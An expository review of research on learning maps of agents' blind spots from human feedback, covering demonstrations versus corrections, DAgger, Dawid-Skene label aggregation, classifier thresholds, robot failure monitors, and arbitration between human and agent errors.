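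Corrections reveal the blind spot where the paddle is at a distance of one from a bad fruit. They miss the worst blind spot, directly under the fruit, because the oracle never lets the paddle get there. An agent that later starts a round in that position has no label marking it as a place to ask for help.

The same thing happens in Flappy Bird. A demonstrator flies low at a copper pipe from the start, so the data never include the bird flying high there. When the agent controls the bird under supervision, the bird drifts somewhat too high before the oracle interrupts, and the labels come from states the agent is likely to visit on its own.

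### Scores with strict and lenient oracles

Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored each map by its F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged states that are blind spots, and recall is the share of blind spots that the map flags. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect map and low if either precision or recall is low. For instance, a score of 0.084 means that at least one of them is 8.4 per cent or lower. In the Catcher results, "seen" states are those that came up during feedback collection, and "unseen" states are the rest.

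| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct judgement | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, mismatches only | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches only | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

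With a strict oracle, replacing random states with demonstrations cuts the score from above 0.99 to below 0.5. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the drop to the correlated states that demonstrations and corrections produce. Action-mismatch noise can't be the reason, because a strict oracle produces almost none, and reviewing the mismatches makes almost no difference.

The map fails even where it has data, scoring below 0.5 on seen states, for which it had labels. The two rounds of Catcher suggest an explanation. A demonstrator stands close to a fruit only when the fruit is good, so an observed state can have many labels but none that marks an action as unacceptable. More demonstrations of the same kind would add more labels marking actions as acceptable. Random states include both good and bad fruit at every distance, so they soon reveal the unacceptable action.

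Corrections from a strict oracle do no better, at 0.478, because the oracle interrupts as soon as the agent steps towards a bad fruit. The paddle therefore follows much the same path as in a demonstration. A lenient oracle lets the agent get closer, and corrections become the best of the three realistic kinds of feedback, with 0.636 on seen states against 0.209 for demonstrations. A supervisor who tolerates small mistakes therefore learns more about large ones, but tolerating them on a real road is risky.

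Comparing F1 scores within the strict or lenient column is safer than comparing them across columns, because F1 depends on how common blind spots are. A map that flagged every state would score 0.67 if half the states were blind spots but only 0.18 if a tenth were. A lenient oracle leaves fewer blind spots to find, and this alone lowers the scores.

### Why reviewing mismatches can make the map worse

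With a lenient oracle, reviews lowered the score from 0.209 to 0.084 on seen states and from 0.274 to 0.152 on unseen ones, although replacing a guess with a correct verdict should help.

In the example above, the demonstrations contain three mismatches, at distances of three, four and five steps. The oracle correctly accepts all three, because an agent at least three steps from a bad fruit can safely step towards it. This leaves no warning in the data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report the same effect in their experiments, where the few unacceptable labels left after the review gave a poor estimate of how common blind spots are. The program needs this estimate to combine noisy labels into a map.

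The false alarms also protected the agent. With a map trained on raw mismatches, the agent asks for help while it is still far from the fruit. The human moves the paddle away, and the agent never reaches the dangerous states that the map mislabels. With the reviewed map, the agent doesn't ask and moves towards the fruit, into states where the demonstrations had shown only good fruit. In Flappy Bird, an agent using the reviewed map from a lenient oracle earned even less reward than one that never asked for help.

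The oracle's verdicts were accurate but covered only states the demonstrator had visited. This kind of review removes false alarms but does not find any blind spots that were missed. Before relying on it, engineers would need labels from the states the agent enters when it acts alone.

### Labels on the learner's own states

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, had met the same difficulty earlier. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse a learner that trains on an expert's recorded states and then acts by itself. Suppose it chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

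$$T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can put it in states the expert never visited, where it may fail at every remaining step. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost can reach 10, even though the learner would average only 0.1 mistakes along the expert's path. Ross and colleagues note that this limit is tight, meaning that in some tasks the cost grows with the square of the length.

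Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself while the expert says what they would have done in each state it visits. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats. Over several rounds, the data come to cover the states the learner reaches.

If the learner has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, it loses at most $uT\epsilon$ in reward relative to the expert. Here $u$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 2$ and the same numbers as before, the limit falls from 10 to 0.2. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one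 for recorded demonstrations.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the best available policy can imitate the expert, and an agent with a missing feature has no policy that does this well. DAgger therefore does not fix blind spots, but its argument for collecting labels in the states the agent visits still applies. Those labels improve a map of blind spots because the agent must decide in those states whether to ask a human.

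Corrections supply only some of these labels. In DAgger's simplest form, the learner keeps control after a mistake while the expert records what they would have done. A supervisor who gives corrections stops the mistake, so the data cover only the states an agent would visit if it always received help in time. A deployed agent with an imperfect map will sometimes fail to ask for help and continue past the point where a supervisor would have stepped in. Repeating the process would help. Engineers could deploy the agent with a first map, have a human supervise it, and train a second map on the mistakes the first one missed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not test this.

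A recent result suggests that labels on the learner's own states are most useful when the expert knows more than the learner. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) used optimisation programs as experts to train policies that assign arriving patients to physicians. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the expert knew in advance which patients would arrive. When the expert had to plan without knowing the future, learning from a single batch of demonstrations already worked well.

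Blind spots always involve a human who knows something the agent does not, and Gawas and colleagues found the gains in a similar case. But they studied one simulated scheduling problem, and their best-informed expert knew the future rather than a hidden feature of the present.

### Spreading corrections to predicted states

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a way to label the states that corrections miss, without sending the agent into them. The program uses the correction data to estimate how the agent's actions change its observations. Whenever the oracle rejects an action, the program predicts the states that action would have led to over the next few steps and marks them as unacceptable too. In the Catcher example, when the oracle rejects a move at a distance of one, the program predicts that the paddle would have ended up directly under the fruit and marks that state as unacceptable.

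To test how much the missing labels mattered, the experiment first let the agent act in the modified game without interruption while the oracle recorded its verdicts, which would be unacceptable on a real road. In Catcher, the map built from these complete labels led to much higher reward than one built from ordinary corrections. Spreading the labels from ordinary corrections forward brought the reward to a similar level without the agent having to enter the dangerous states. In Flappy Bird, ordinary corrections already led to higher reward than never asking, with queries at about 15 per cent of steps, and the extra labels moved the reward closer to the best possible.

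The method can mark safe states as dangerous, for example if the prediction is wrong or the agent would have turned away in time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a few such errors because they make the agent more cautious. They also suggest a variant, which they did not test, in which the warning weakens with each predicted step. Prediction is easy in Catcher, where the paddle moves in a line and the fruit falls at constant speed. The researchers acknowledge that it may be difficult with high-dimensional observations, such as camera images, and propose predicting a simpler summary of the situation instead.

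*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a similar idea. Its system shows a human the path an agent is about to follow, and the human takes over if the path looks dangerous. The system then treats the corrective action as the human's preferred choice in each of the next $L$ predicted states as well, and trains the agent's policy on those preferences.

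A small $L$ leaves risky states without labels, but a large $L$ gives some of them wrong labels. For example, if a driver swerves left to avoid a parked lorry, swerving left is probably also right a few metres further on, but fifty metres on it may lead into a wall. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the human. The limit depends on three errors: the difference between the labelled states and those the agent visits, the inaccuracy of the spread labels, and the error left over from training. Increasing $L$ can reduce the first error but raise the second.

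The experiments covered simulated driving and robot manipulation, with both people and programs as supervisors. The agents needed fewer interactions to learn than with an earlier intervention method. This supports spreading a human's objections forward, but these agents could learn the right behaviour once shown it. An agent with a missing feature can use the spread labels only to learn when to ask a human.

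### Adding corrections to demonstrations

The second remedy, from 2020, was to combine demonstrations and corrections. Engineers may already have recordings of people doing the task, and could then ask for a short supervised session. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fixed the number of demonstration labels at 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, then added increasing numbers of correction labels. In Catcher, they used the forward spreading described above.

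In Catcher, the F1 score on seen states rose considerably as corrections were added, as did the agent's reward compared with demonstrations alone. Reward also improved in Flappy Bird. Part of the gain may come from having more labels rather than from the corrections themselves. A comparison with the same total number of demonstration labels would separate these effects, though the bias in Catcher suggests that more demonstrations would help little.

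A program can also choose which kind of feedback to request as it learns. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, built a simulated robot that learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. It can ask for seven kinds of feedback, including approval of its actions, corrections, and demonstrations that it compares with its own policy. For each batch of states, the robot chooses a kind by weighing how informative each has been, how much effort it takes to give, and how likely the human is to respond.

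In Anand and Saisubramanian's version of demonstrations, the robot picks the state and the human shows a safe action there, so a careful human no longer keeps dangerous states out of the data, which was a problem in Catcher. Action-mismatch noise remains, because the robot labels every mismatched action unacceptable. With corrections, the robot goes further and, after an interruption, treats every action except the human's as unacceptable in that state. Anand and Saisubramanian report that choosing among the kinds of feedback made learning more efficient in four simulated settings, but they assume that human feedback is immediate and accurate. On a real road, someone would also have to create the situations the robot asks about.

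### Correcting robots before or after a mistake

The timing of corrections also affects which states the data contain. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared reactive and proactive corrections on a real robot arm. In the reactive condition, the operator watched the arm and took over when an error happened or looked likely. Proactive corrections used a headset that showed the operator the arm's planned movement over the next 1.5 seconds, and the operator took over before the expected error.

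The main test of timing covered four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Jiang and colleagues trained a starting policy for each task, using three demonstrations for the banana and ten for each of the others. They then collected five episodes of each kind of correction and trained the policy further in one of two ways. The imitation method trains the policy to copy the human's corrective movements. The preference method trains it to favour those movements over the ones the robot had planned. The team ran each resulting policy 25 times per task.

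| Further training | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Imitation | Reactive | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation | Proactive | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Imitation | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference | Reactive | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference | Proactive | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
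| Preference | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

With imitation, earlier corrections made little difference. The averages were 37 and 40 per cent, and a difference of three successes in a hundred attempts could easily be chance. With the preference method, proactive corrections were better on every task and raised the average from 31 to 54 per cent.

The headline result is a rise from 44.0 to 70.3 per cent, averaged over the four tasks and three starting dataset sizes. It compares reactive corrections under imitation with proactive corrections under the preference method, so both the timing and the training method changed. The table shows that neither change alone accounts for the rise. Switching to the preference method while keeping reactive corrections lowered the average.

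The mixed data, two proactive and three reactive episodes, gave the best imitation results on all four tasks, which fits the 2020 finding that data from different sources complement each other. With the preference method, the same data did worse than either kind of correction alone on every task, and worse than the starting policy on every task except the lemon. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value of mixing depends on the training method, but do not explain why the preference results were so poor. Each result comes from 25 attempts by a policy trained on five correction episodes, so another set of episodes might give different results.

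Proactive corrections had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Reactive data contain many recoveries from errors, and policies trained on such data often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Over 120 successful runs with the imitation method, Jiang and colleagues counted 214 unnecessary recoveries after reactive training and 21 after proactive training.

The advantage may not extend to blind-spot maps. These robots were learning to do the task better, so time spent near errors was partly wasted. A map needs examples from near the errors, and an operator who intervenes early keeps those examples out of the data, as the strict oracle did in Catcher. A preview could make up for this if the program saved the planned movement that the operator rejected and marked the states it would have led to, but nobody in these studies trained a blind-spot map that way.

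## Turning noisy labels into a map of likely failures

Every kind of feedback produces a set of observed states with labels of 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. These labels are not yet a map of blind spots, because some states have contradictory labels, many have none, and blind spots may be rare. Ramakrishnan and colleagues group the labels by observed state and estimate which of those states are blind spots. They then train a classifier on the estimates, so that the map also covers states nobody visited, and set the threshold above which the agent asks for help. Each step uses the previous step's output as if it were correct, so an early mistake affects every later step.

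### Grouping the labels

Suppose demonstrations of Catcher produce thirty labels for three observed states. State A has nine matches and one mismatch, state B has five of each, and state C has ten matches.

State A could be a safe state where the demonstrator once made a harmless detour, or a blind spot where one fruit in ten was bad. Its ten labels alone aren't enough to tell which, but labels from other states help because they give some idea of how often harmless mismatches occur.

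Grouping works in Catcher because the same few positions keep coming up. A car's camera almost never records the same image twice, so nearly every group would hold a single label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest clustering similar states first, or describing them with fewer features, but they tested neither. A cluster that mixed safe states with blind spots would add contradictory labels.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

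The researchers combine the labels using an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They chose it because it has few parameters, works with sparse data and had performed consistently well on other problems.

The algorithm estimates two things at once. The prior, $\theta$, is the share of observed states that are blind spots. The confusion matrix records how often each kind of state receives each label:

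| True status of the observed state | Label "acceptable" | Label "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1-f$ | $f$ |
| Blind spot | $1-b$ | $b$ |

Here $f$ is the rate of false alarms in safe states, and $b$ is the rate at which blind spots produce an unacceptable label. A blind spot can also produce many acceptable labels.

If we knew which states were blind spots, we could find $\theta$, $b$ and $f$ by counting. If we knew those three numbers, we could work out how likely each state was to be a blind spot. The algorithm, a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

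Let state $i$ have $n_i$ labels, of which $u_i$ are unacceptable, and let $p_i$ be the current probability that it is a blind spot. The starting guess is the share of unacceptable labels, $p_i = u_i/n_i$. The M step then computes the prior and the two rates over all $N$ observed states, counting each state partly as a blind spot and partly as safe:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i p_i u_i}{\sum_i p_i n_i} \qquad f = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,u_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,n_i}$$

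The E step uses these numbers to update the probability for each state:

$$p_i = \frac{\theta\, b^{u_i}(1-b)^{n_i-u_i}}{\theta\, b^{u_i}(1-b)^{n_i-u_i} + (1-\theta)\, f^{u_i}(1-f)^{n_i-u_i}}$$

The program repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

The three Catcher states have starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0, which average to a prior of 0.2. Weighting the labels by these probabilities gives the blind-spot class 6 labels, of which 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.6 are unacceptable, so $b$ is 0.43. The safe class has the other 24 labels, of which 3.4 are unacceptable, so $f$ is 0.14.

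State B has five unacceptable labels in ten, much closer to the 43 per cent expected of a blind spot than to the 14 per cent expected of a safe state. In the E step, the blind-spot product for B is 0.2 × 0.43⁵ × 0.57⁵, or about 0.00018, and the safe product is 0.8 × 0.14⁵ × 0.86⁵, or about 0.00002. The probability that B is a blind spot therefore rises to 0.89.

| State | Acceptable / unacceptable | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
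|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 5 / 5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.997 |
| C | 10 / 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The single mismatch in state A is about what the false-alarm rate predicts, so the algorithm treats it as noise.

### Why direct judgement changes the answer

If the same thirty labels come from an oracle that judged the agent's own action, a safe observed state can never receive an unacceptable label, because by definition it corresponds to no real state in which that action is unacceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix the safe row of the confusion matrix at 100 per cent acceptable, and the algorithm only has to estimate $\theta$ and $b$.

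With $f = 0$, the safe product in the E step is zero for any state that has an unacceptable label. The probability for state A therefore becomes 1 with the same counts as before, because its one bad label in ten is now a rejected action rather than a mismatch, which was only weak evidence.

Ten acceptable labels do not prove that state C is safe, so it still needs an estimate. If we run the constrained algorithm on the three states until it converges, it estimates that a blind spot gets an unacceptable label about 29 per cent of the time. A blind spot would then get ten acceptable labels in a row about 3 per cent of the time. Combining this with the prior, which has risen to 0.69, gives a probability of about 0.07 that state C is a blind spot.

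Mismatches do not allow this shortcut, because fixing $f$ at zero would turn every harmless detour into a blind spot.

The fixed row also makes no allowance for mistakes by the judge. If a person wrongly rejects one acceptable action in a thousand, a safe state with a thousand labels has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false rejection, which is enough to mark it permanently as a blind spot.

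### Where the estimates go wrong

The algorithm uses a single rate $b$ for all blind spots. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024), a paper on inferring true labels and labelers' abilities, notes that the Dawid-Skene model assumes all items are alike, so it does not suit cases where every question can be different. Blind spots differ in how often the danger appears. Ambulances might be half of the large white vehicles outside a hospital but one in a thousand on a country road. Both places are blind spots by the formal definition, but the country road will produce almost no mismatches and look safe, so the method is weakest at finding rare dangers from mismatch data.

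Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much damage this kind of variation can do. They asked seven language models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer, and collected 52,500 judgements. The ten judgements of one answer tended to agree, even when they were wrong, because some answers are simply harder to judge than others. If the correlation between two judgements of the same item is $\rho$, then $n$ judgements carry as much information as

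$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

The standard model ignores this correlation. Zhang and Martinez fitted it in 42 settings, and it underestimated the total error rate in all of them. Its 95 per cent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value computed from human labels. Zhang and Martinez propose giving each item its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This raised the intervals' coverage to 90 per cent on the balanced half. It seems a natural fix for blind spots with different shares of dangerous real states, though the evidence comes only from language models marking answers.

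They also prove how many labels the estimates require. One label per state determines only the overall share of mismatches. A share of 20 per cent could mean that a fifth of states are blind spots and always produce a mismatch, or that two-fifths are and do so half the time. In the standard model, three labels per state are enough to identify the prior and both error rates, as long as the labels are independent and blind spots receive more unacceptable labels than safe states. If the correlation between labels is unknown, five are enough in almost every case. Rates estimated from other states can be used for a rarely visited state, but some states must have several labels.

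Swapping "safe" and "blind spot" throughout the model, along with their rates, fits the data equally well, so the equations alone don't determine which class is which. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) notes this problem for this family of models. The starting guess normally prevents a swap. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts from the assumption that most labels are right, and reports a better fit on held-out data than the best of 30 random starts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' starting guess similarly ties the blind-spot class to a high share of unacceptable labels.

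Even with a sensible start, the algorithm can still sort states into the wrong two groups. In Catcher, the agent and an optimal demonstrator always agree in safe states on the left-hand side, but on the right they sometimes choose different acceptable actions, so safe states there contain mismatches. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the algorithm separated the states with no mismatches from all the others, which put many safe states in the blind-spot class. With 50,000 labels, its accuracy was only 0.477. More labels would not fix this, because the data really do divide that way.

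The pipeline also assumes a single judge. *TrueLabel + Confusions* tried a model in which several judges shared one confusion matrix and found it too rigid to capture the differences between them. A map built from the labels of both strict and lenient supervisors would have the same problem unless each supervisor had a separate matrix.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the algorithm with two simpler ways of handling the labels. Majority vote gives each observed state its most common label. The other method passes every label to the classifier as a separate example.

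In the Catcher example, majority vote would call A and C safe and leave B tied. This method can miss blind spots because they usually produce more acceptable labels than unacceptable ones. But skipping aggregation distorts the prior. If half of all observed states were blind spots, one in ten real situations in each was dangerous, and there were no false alarms, only 5 per cent of the labels would be unacceptable.

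The researchers ran the whole experiment 25 times in Catcher with increasing label budgets and plotted the average F1 score on the labeled states. All the labels came from mismatches, where they expected aggregation to help most.

| States chosen by | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Dawid-Skene much better than both alternatives | Dawid-Skene much better than both alternatives |
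| The oracle's demonstrations | Dawid-Skene better than both alternatives | Dawid-Skene level with majority vote, much better than no aggregation |

They report similar trends in Flappy Bird. The gain was clearest with the unrealistic random states. In the most realistic condition, where a lenient oracle gave demonstrations, the algorithm did no better than counting votes. The researchers attribute this to harmless mismatches that an unsupervised method can't fully identify.

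The comparison does not cover corrections. For these, an even simpler rule would classify a state as a blind spot if it has any unacceptable label, and as safe otherwise. The constrained algorithm also classifies every state with an unacceptable label as a blind spot, so it can improve on the rule only by estimating the risk in the remaining states and the overall prior. Nobody has measured how much these estimates help.

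### Training the classifier on rare blind spots

After aggregation, each visited state has an estimated label and a confidence. After one round, for example, state B would enter the training data as a blind spot with a weight of 0.89. The next step is to predict which unlabeled states are blind spots.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. A tree for Catcher might split states first by whether the fruit is on the right-hand side and then by whether the paddle is within two steps of it. The forest averages its trees' predictions to give each state a probability. Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose settings such as tree size by trying random combinations and keeping the one with the best average F1 score over three splits of the data.

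If few of the examples are blind spots, the forest may learn to label every state safe. With 50 blind spots among 1,000 observed states, a classifier that did so would be right 95 per cent of the time but would find no blind spots. To prevent this, the researchers use oversampling. They first set aside 30 per cent of the data for choosing the threshold, then repeat the blind-spot examples in the rest until the two classes are equally common. In this example, the remaining 700 states include 35 blind spots, and each must appear 19 times to match the 665 safe states.

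Repeating blind spots gives them more weight when the forest is trained, but 19 copies of one blind spot contain no more information than one. The copies can make the trees fit the particular states in the sample too closely. If copies of the same state land in both the training and test parts of a split, they can also make the chosen settings look better than they are. The papers do not say whether the researchers made the copies before or after splitting the data into three.

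Oversampling also inflates the probabilities. In the example, it multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 19, so a state with a true probability of 10 per cent would get a score of about 68 per cent from an otherwise perfect classifier. A threshold of 50 per cent would flag every state with a true probability above 5 per cent.

### Setting the threshold

The researchers correct for this with the 30 per cent of the data they set aside. They try different thresholds and choose the one at which the share of flagged states matches the prior estimated by the Dawid-Skene algorithm. With 300 states set aside and an estimated prior of 5 per cent, they choose the threshold that flags the 15 states with the highest scores. The inflated scores do no harm here because oversampling changes their size much more than their order.

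The papers call this calibration, but statisticians usually mean something stronger by the word. If scores are calibrated in their sense, one in five states with a score of 0.2 is a blind spot. Matching the prior changes the cutoff but not the scores. An engineer who wanted to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of a query would first have to convert the scores back to probabilities, for instance by dividing the odds by 19.

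Matching the prior also ensures only that the map flags the right number of states. A classifier that scored states at random would also flag 15 of the 300, and about one of them would be a blind spot. If the prior is wrong, even a perfect ranking leads to the wrong number of flagged states. With an estimate of 2 per cent instead of 5, the map would flag 6 states and miss at least 9 of the 15 blind spots. The prior was estimated wrongly when the demonstrators chose acceptable actions that were not the best.

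The prior is a proportion of states, not of time steps, so an agent that spends 40 per cent of its steps in the flagged 5 per cent of states will ask for help at 40 per cent of its steps.

### If blind spots follow no visible pattern

Predictions for unvisited states rely on blind spots correlating with features the agent observes. If blind spots were instead a random 5 per cent of states, a map that flagged 5 per cent of the unvisited states would find 5 per cent of their blind spots, and 5 per cent of its flags would be correct. Its F1 score would be 0.05, however accurate its labels were.

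The agent can act alone some of the time because the hidden feature is correlated with what it observes. Without that correlation, it would usually need help more often. If ambulances came in every size and colour, any vehicle could be one, and the formal definition would make every encounter with a vehicle a blind spot. An accurate map would then be easy to learn, but the car would have to ask for help beside every vehicle.

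The map may also be accurate only where the labels were collected. A map that links ambulances to large white vehicles would fail in a town where ambulances are yellow. Testing on the 30 per cent of data set aside would not reveal this, because that data comes from the same place as the rest.

### Predicting failure from images and deep policies

Catcher's three numbers are a much simpler input than a camera image. *SMARLA* (2023) is closest to the original design. It uses a random forest to predict safety violations by deep reinforcement-learning agents, whose policies are neural networks. Its inputs are abstract states, each representing a group of similar detailed states, much like the clusters Ramakrishnan and colleagues had suggested. SMARLA learns to recognise unsafe episodes, whereas the blind-spot map learns from a human's verdict on each action.

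*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that does not use the grouping. It is designed for vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small second network takes the numbers from the policy network's last layer and outputs a failure score. It is trained on complete runs, each with a single success-or-failure label, so nobody has to judge individual actions.

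The tests covered three such policies in simulation, with some tasks held out of training. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance (50 per cent with guessing) that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one.

| Source of the failure score | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's uncertainty about its own output (best version on new tasks) | 56% | 62% |
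| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 81% | 74% |
| Trained detector, without memory | 81% | 78% |
| Trained detector, with memory | 82% | 77% |

The first row averages two test settings and the other rows average four, so the gap is only approximate. Still, the policy's own uncertainty predicted failure poorly, while a detector trained on past failures worked reasonably well on new tasks.

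Labelling whole runs has drawbacks too. If a robot drops a pot halfway through a task, training raises the failure score at every step of the run, including the steps before the robot did anything wrong. The robot must also fail often. For its tests on a real arm, *SAFE* collected 30 failed and 30 successful runs for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in total. That many failures is tolerable when the robot misses a grasp, but not when a vehicle collides with an ambulance. Corrections avoid this problem.

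The team set its threshold using conformal prediction, which needs no estimate of how common failures are. The program records the scores of successful runs and sets a cutoff that a new successful run should stay below with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. This limits the rate of false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed failures. The method also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, which is doubtful for new tasks.

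Other recent monitors need no failures for training. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on failed and successful runs) of about 76 per cent in simulation for the best versions of its method. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the observation looks unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. It predicted 91 per cent of failures. Requiring only one of the two signs gave earlier warnings but many more false alarms. Like other novelty detectors and uncertainty estimates, this monitor would miss the ambulance.

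A blind-spot map also scores each state separately. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that checking single inputs and outputs misses failures that build up from related errors over a run. The *SAFE* detector accounts for this by using the whole run so far, but in the examples from the real arm, its alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped. In *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), a visual detector trained on successful and failed runs estimates the current risk, and a second model predicts how the proposed action will change the situation and how risky the result will be. This resembles spreading corrections to predicted states, except that *ReAP* makes its predictions while the robot is running.

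The number of labels needed is still a concern. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reduces it by first training a monitor on unlabelled robot recordings to predict features of upcoming images, then training it on a smaller labelled set. Once deployed, the monitor uses only the camera images and the task instruction, so it doesn't need access to the robot's controller.

A separate monitor's independence from the policy could matter for blind spots, because the monitor could have its own sensors, such as a microphone that picks up an ambulance's siren. A detector that reads the policy's internal features can detect the ambulance's markings only if the policy's cameras recorded them and its network kept them. Otherwise, the detector has to rely on size and colour, as a blind-spot map would.

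## When the demonstrator also makes mistakes

A blind-spot map built from demonstrations assumes that when the human and the agent disagree, the human's action was at least as good. But a driver who always pulls over for an ambulance may still misjudge the space a truck needs, and anyone can miss a turn through inattention. A map trained on this driver's mismatches would count the human's errors as the agent's blind spots, and an agent that asked this driver for help near trucks might do worse than if it had acted alone.

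In 2019, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a method for a human and an agent who each have blind spots. It maps the blind spots of each and lets whichever has the lower predicted risk act.

In the driving example, the agent trains in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The human demonstrates only on roads without large trucks, where they are comfortable driving, so the demonstrations include ambulances but few situations the human handles badly. The real world has both trucks and ambulances.

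The agent in this version has the sensors it needs and perceives many features, but it has learned to ignore the ones that made no difference in the simulator. This problem is easier than the one from 2018 because the data already include the feature that distinguishes an ambulance, or something correlated with it. Even if a noisy feature picks up only 30 per cent of ambulances, the agent can hand over control for those.

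### Finding the features the human uses

The method starts with behaviour cloning, training a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, and treat every feature with a non-zero weight as one the human may be using. They also use the model as an estimate of the human's policy.

Cloning helps remove distractors, which are features that differ between the simulator and the real world but do not affect what to do. Suppose the trees are green in the simulator and red in the real world. A novelty detector would flag every real road as unfamiliar, but the clone should ignore tree colour because it does not help predict how the human drives.

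Some features that the human appears to use are redundant. For example, the agent may measure the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, while the clone relies on a camera-based car detector. The agent ignores the detector but isn't missing any information, so counting this feature as missing would mark ordinary traffic as a blind spot.

A greedy elimination step removes such duplicates. The program fits a model to the demonstrations using every feature that either the agent or the clone uses. It then refits the model without each of the clone's extra features, one at a time. If the best reduced model predicts the human's actions as well as the original did, the program permanently drops the feature that model left out and repeats the process. It stops when every further removal lowers accuracy. The clone's remaining extra features are the missing features. The human uses them,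 the agent ignores them, and nothing the agent already uses can replace them.

Greedy elimination can discard features that matter only in combination. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the method kept enough features for high performance in their experiments.

### Deciding who was wrong

The program now labels every state from the simulator and the demonstrations twice, once for each party.

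| Source of the state | Comparison | Agent's label | Human's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The human's predicted action loses little or no reward | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | The human's predicted action loses more than a set amount | Safe | Blind spot |
| Demonstration | Both choose the same action | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstration | They choose different actions and a missing feature is active | Blind spot | Safe |
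| Demonstration | They choose different actions and no missing feature is active | Safe | Blind spot |

The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in its own simulator. The human never drove there, so the clone predicts what they would have done. The program then uses the agent's Q-values from the simulator to compute how much reward that action would lose.

Demonstrations have no Q-values, so the program uses the missing features, each of which is either on or off, to decide whether the agent or the human made the mistake. If the human pulls over where the agent would drive on, and the feature for a nearby ambulance is on, the program attributes the mismatch to the agent. If the human swerves on an empty road, no missing feature is on, so the program attributes the mismatch to human error.

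Labelling the human's random mistakes as blind spots stretches the term, but it helps decide who should have control. Suppose the human makes a random mistake 20 per cent of the time in states where the agent acts perfectly. Maps that ignored these mistakes would rate the human and the agent as equally safe and might give the human control half the time. Labelling the mistakes raises the human's predicted risk, so the agent keeps control. This safeguard may be weaker than it looks, because the program compares the agent's action with the clone's prediction rather than with the recorded action, and the clone averages out isolated mistakes.

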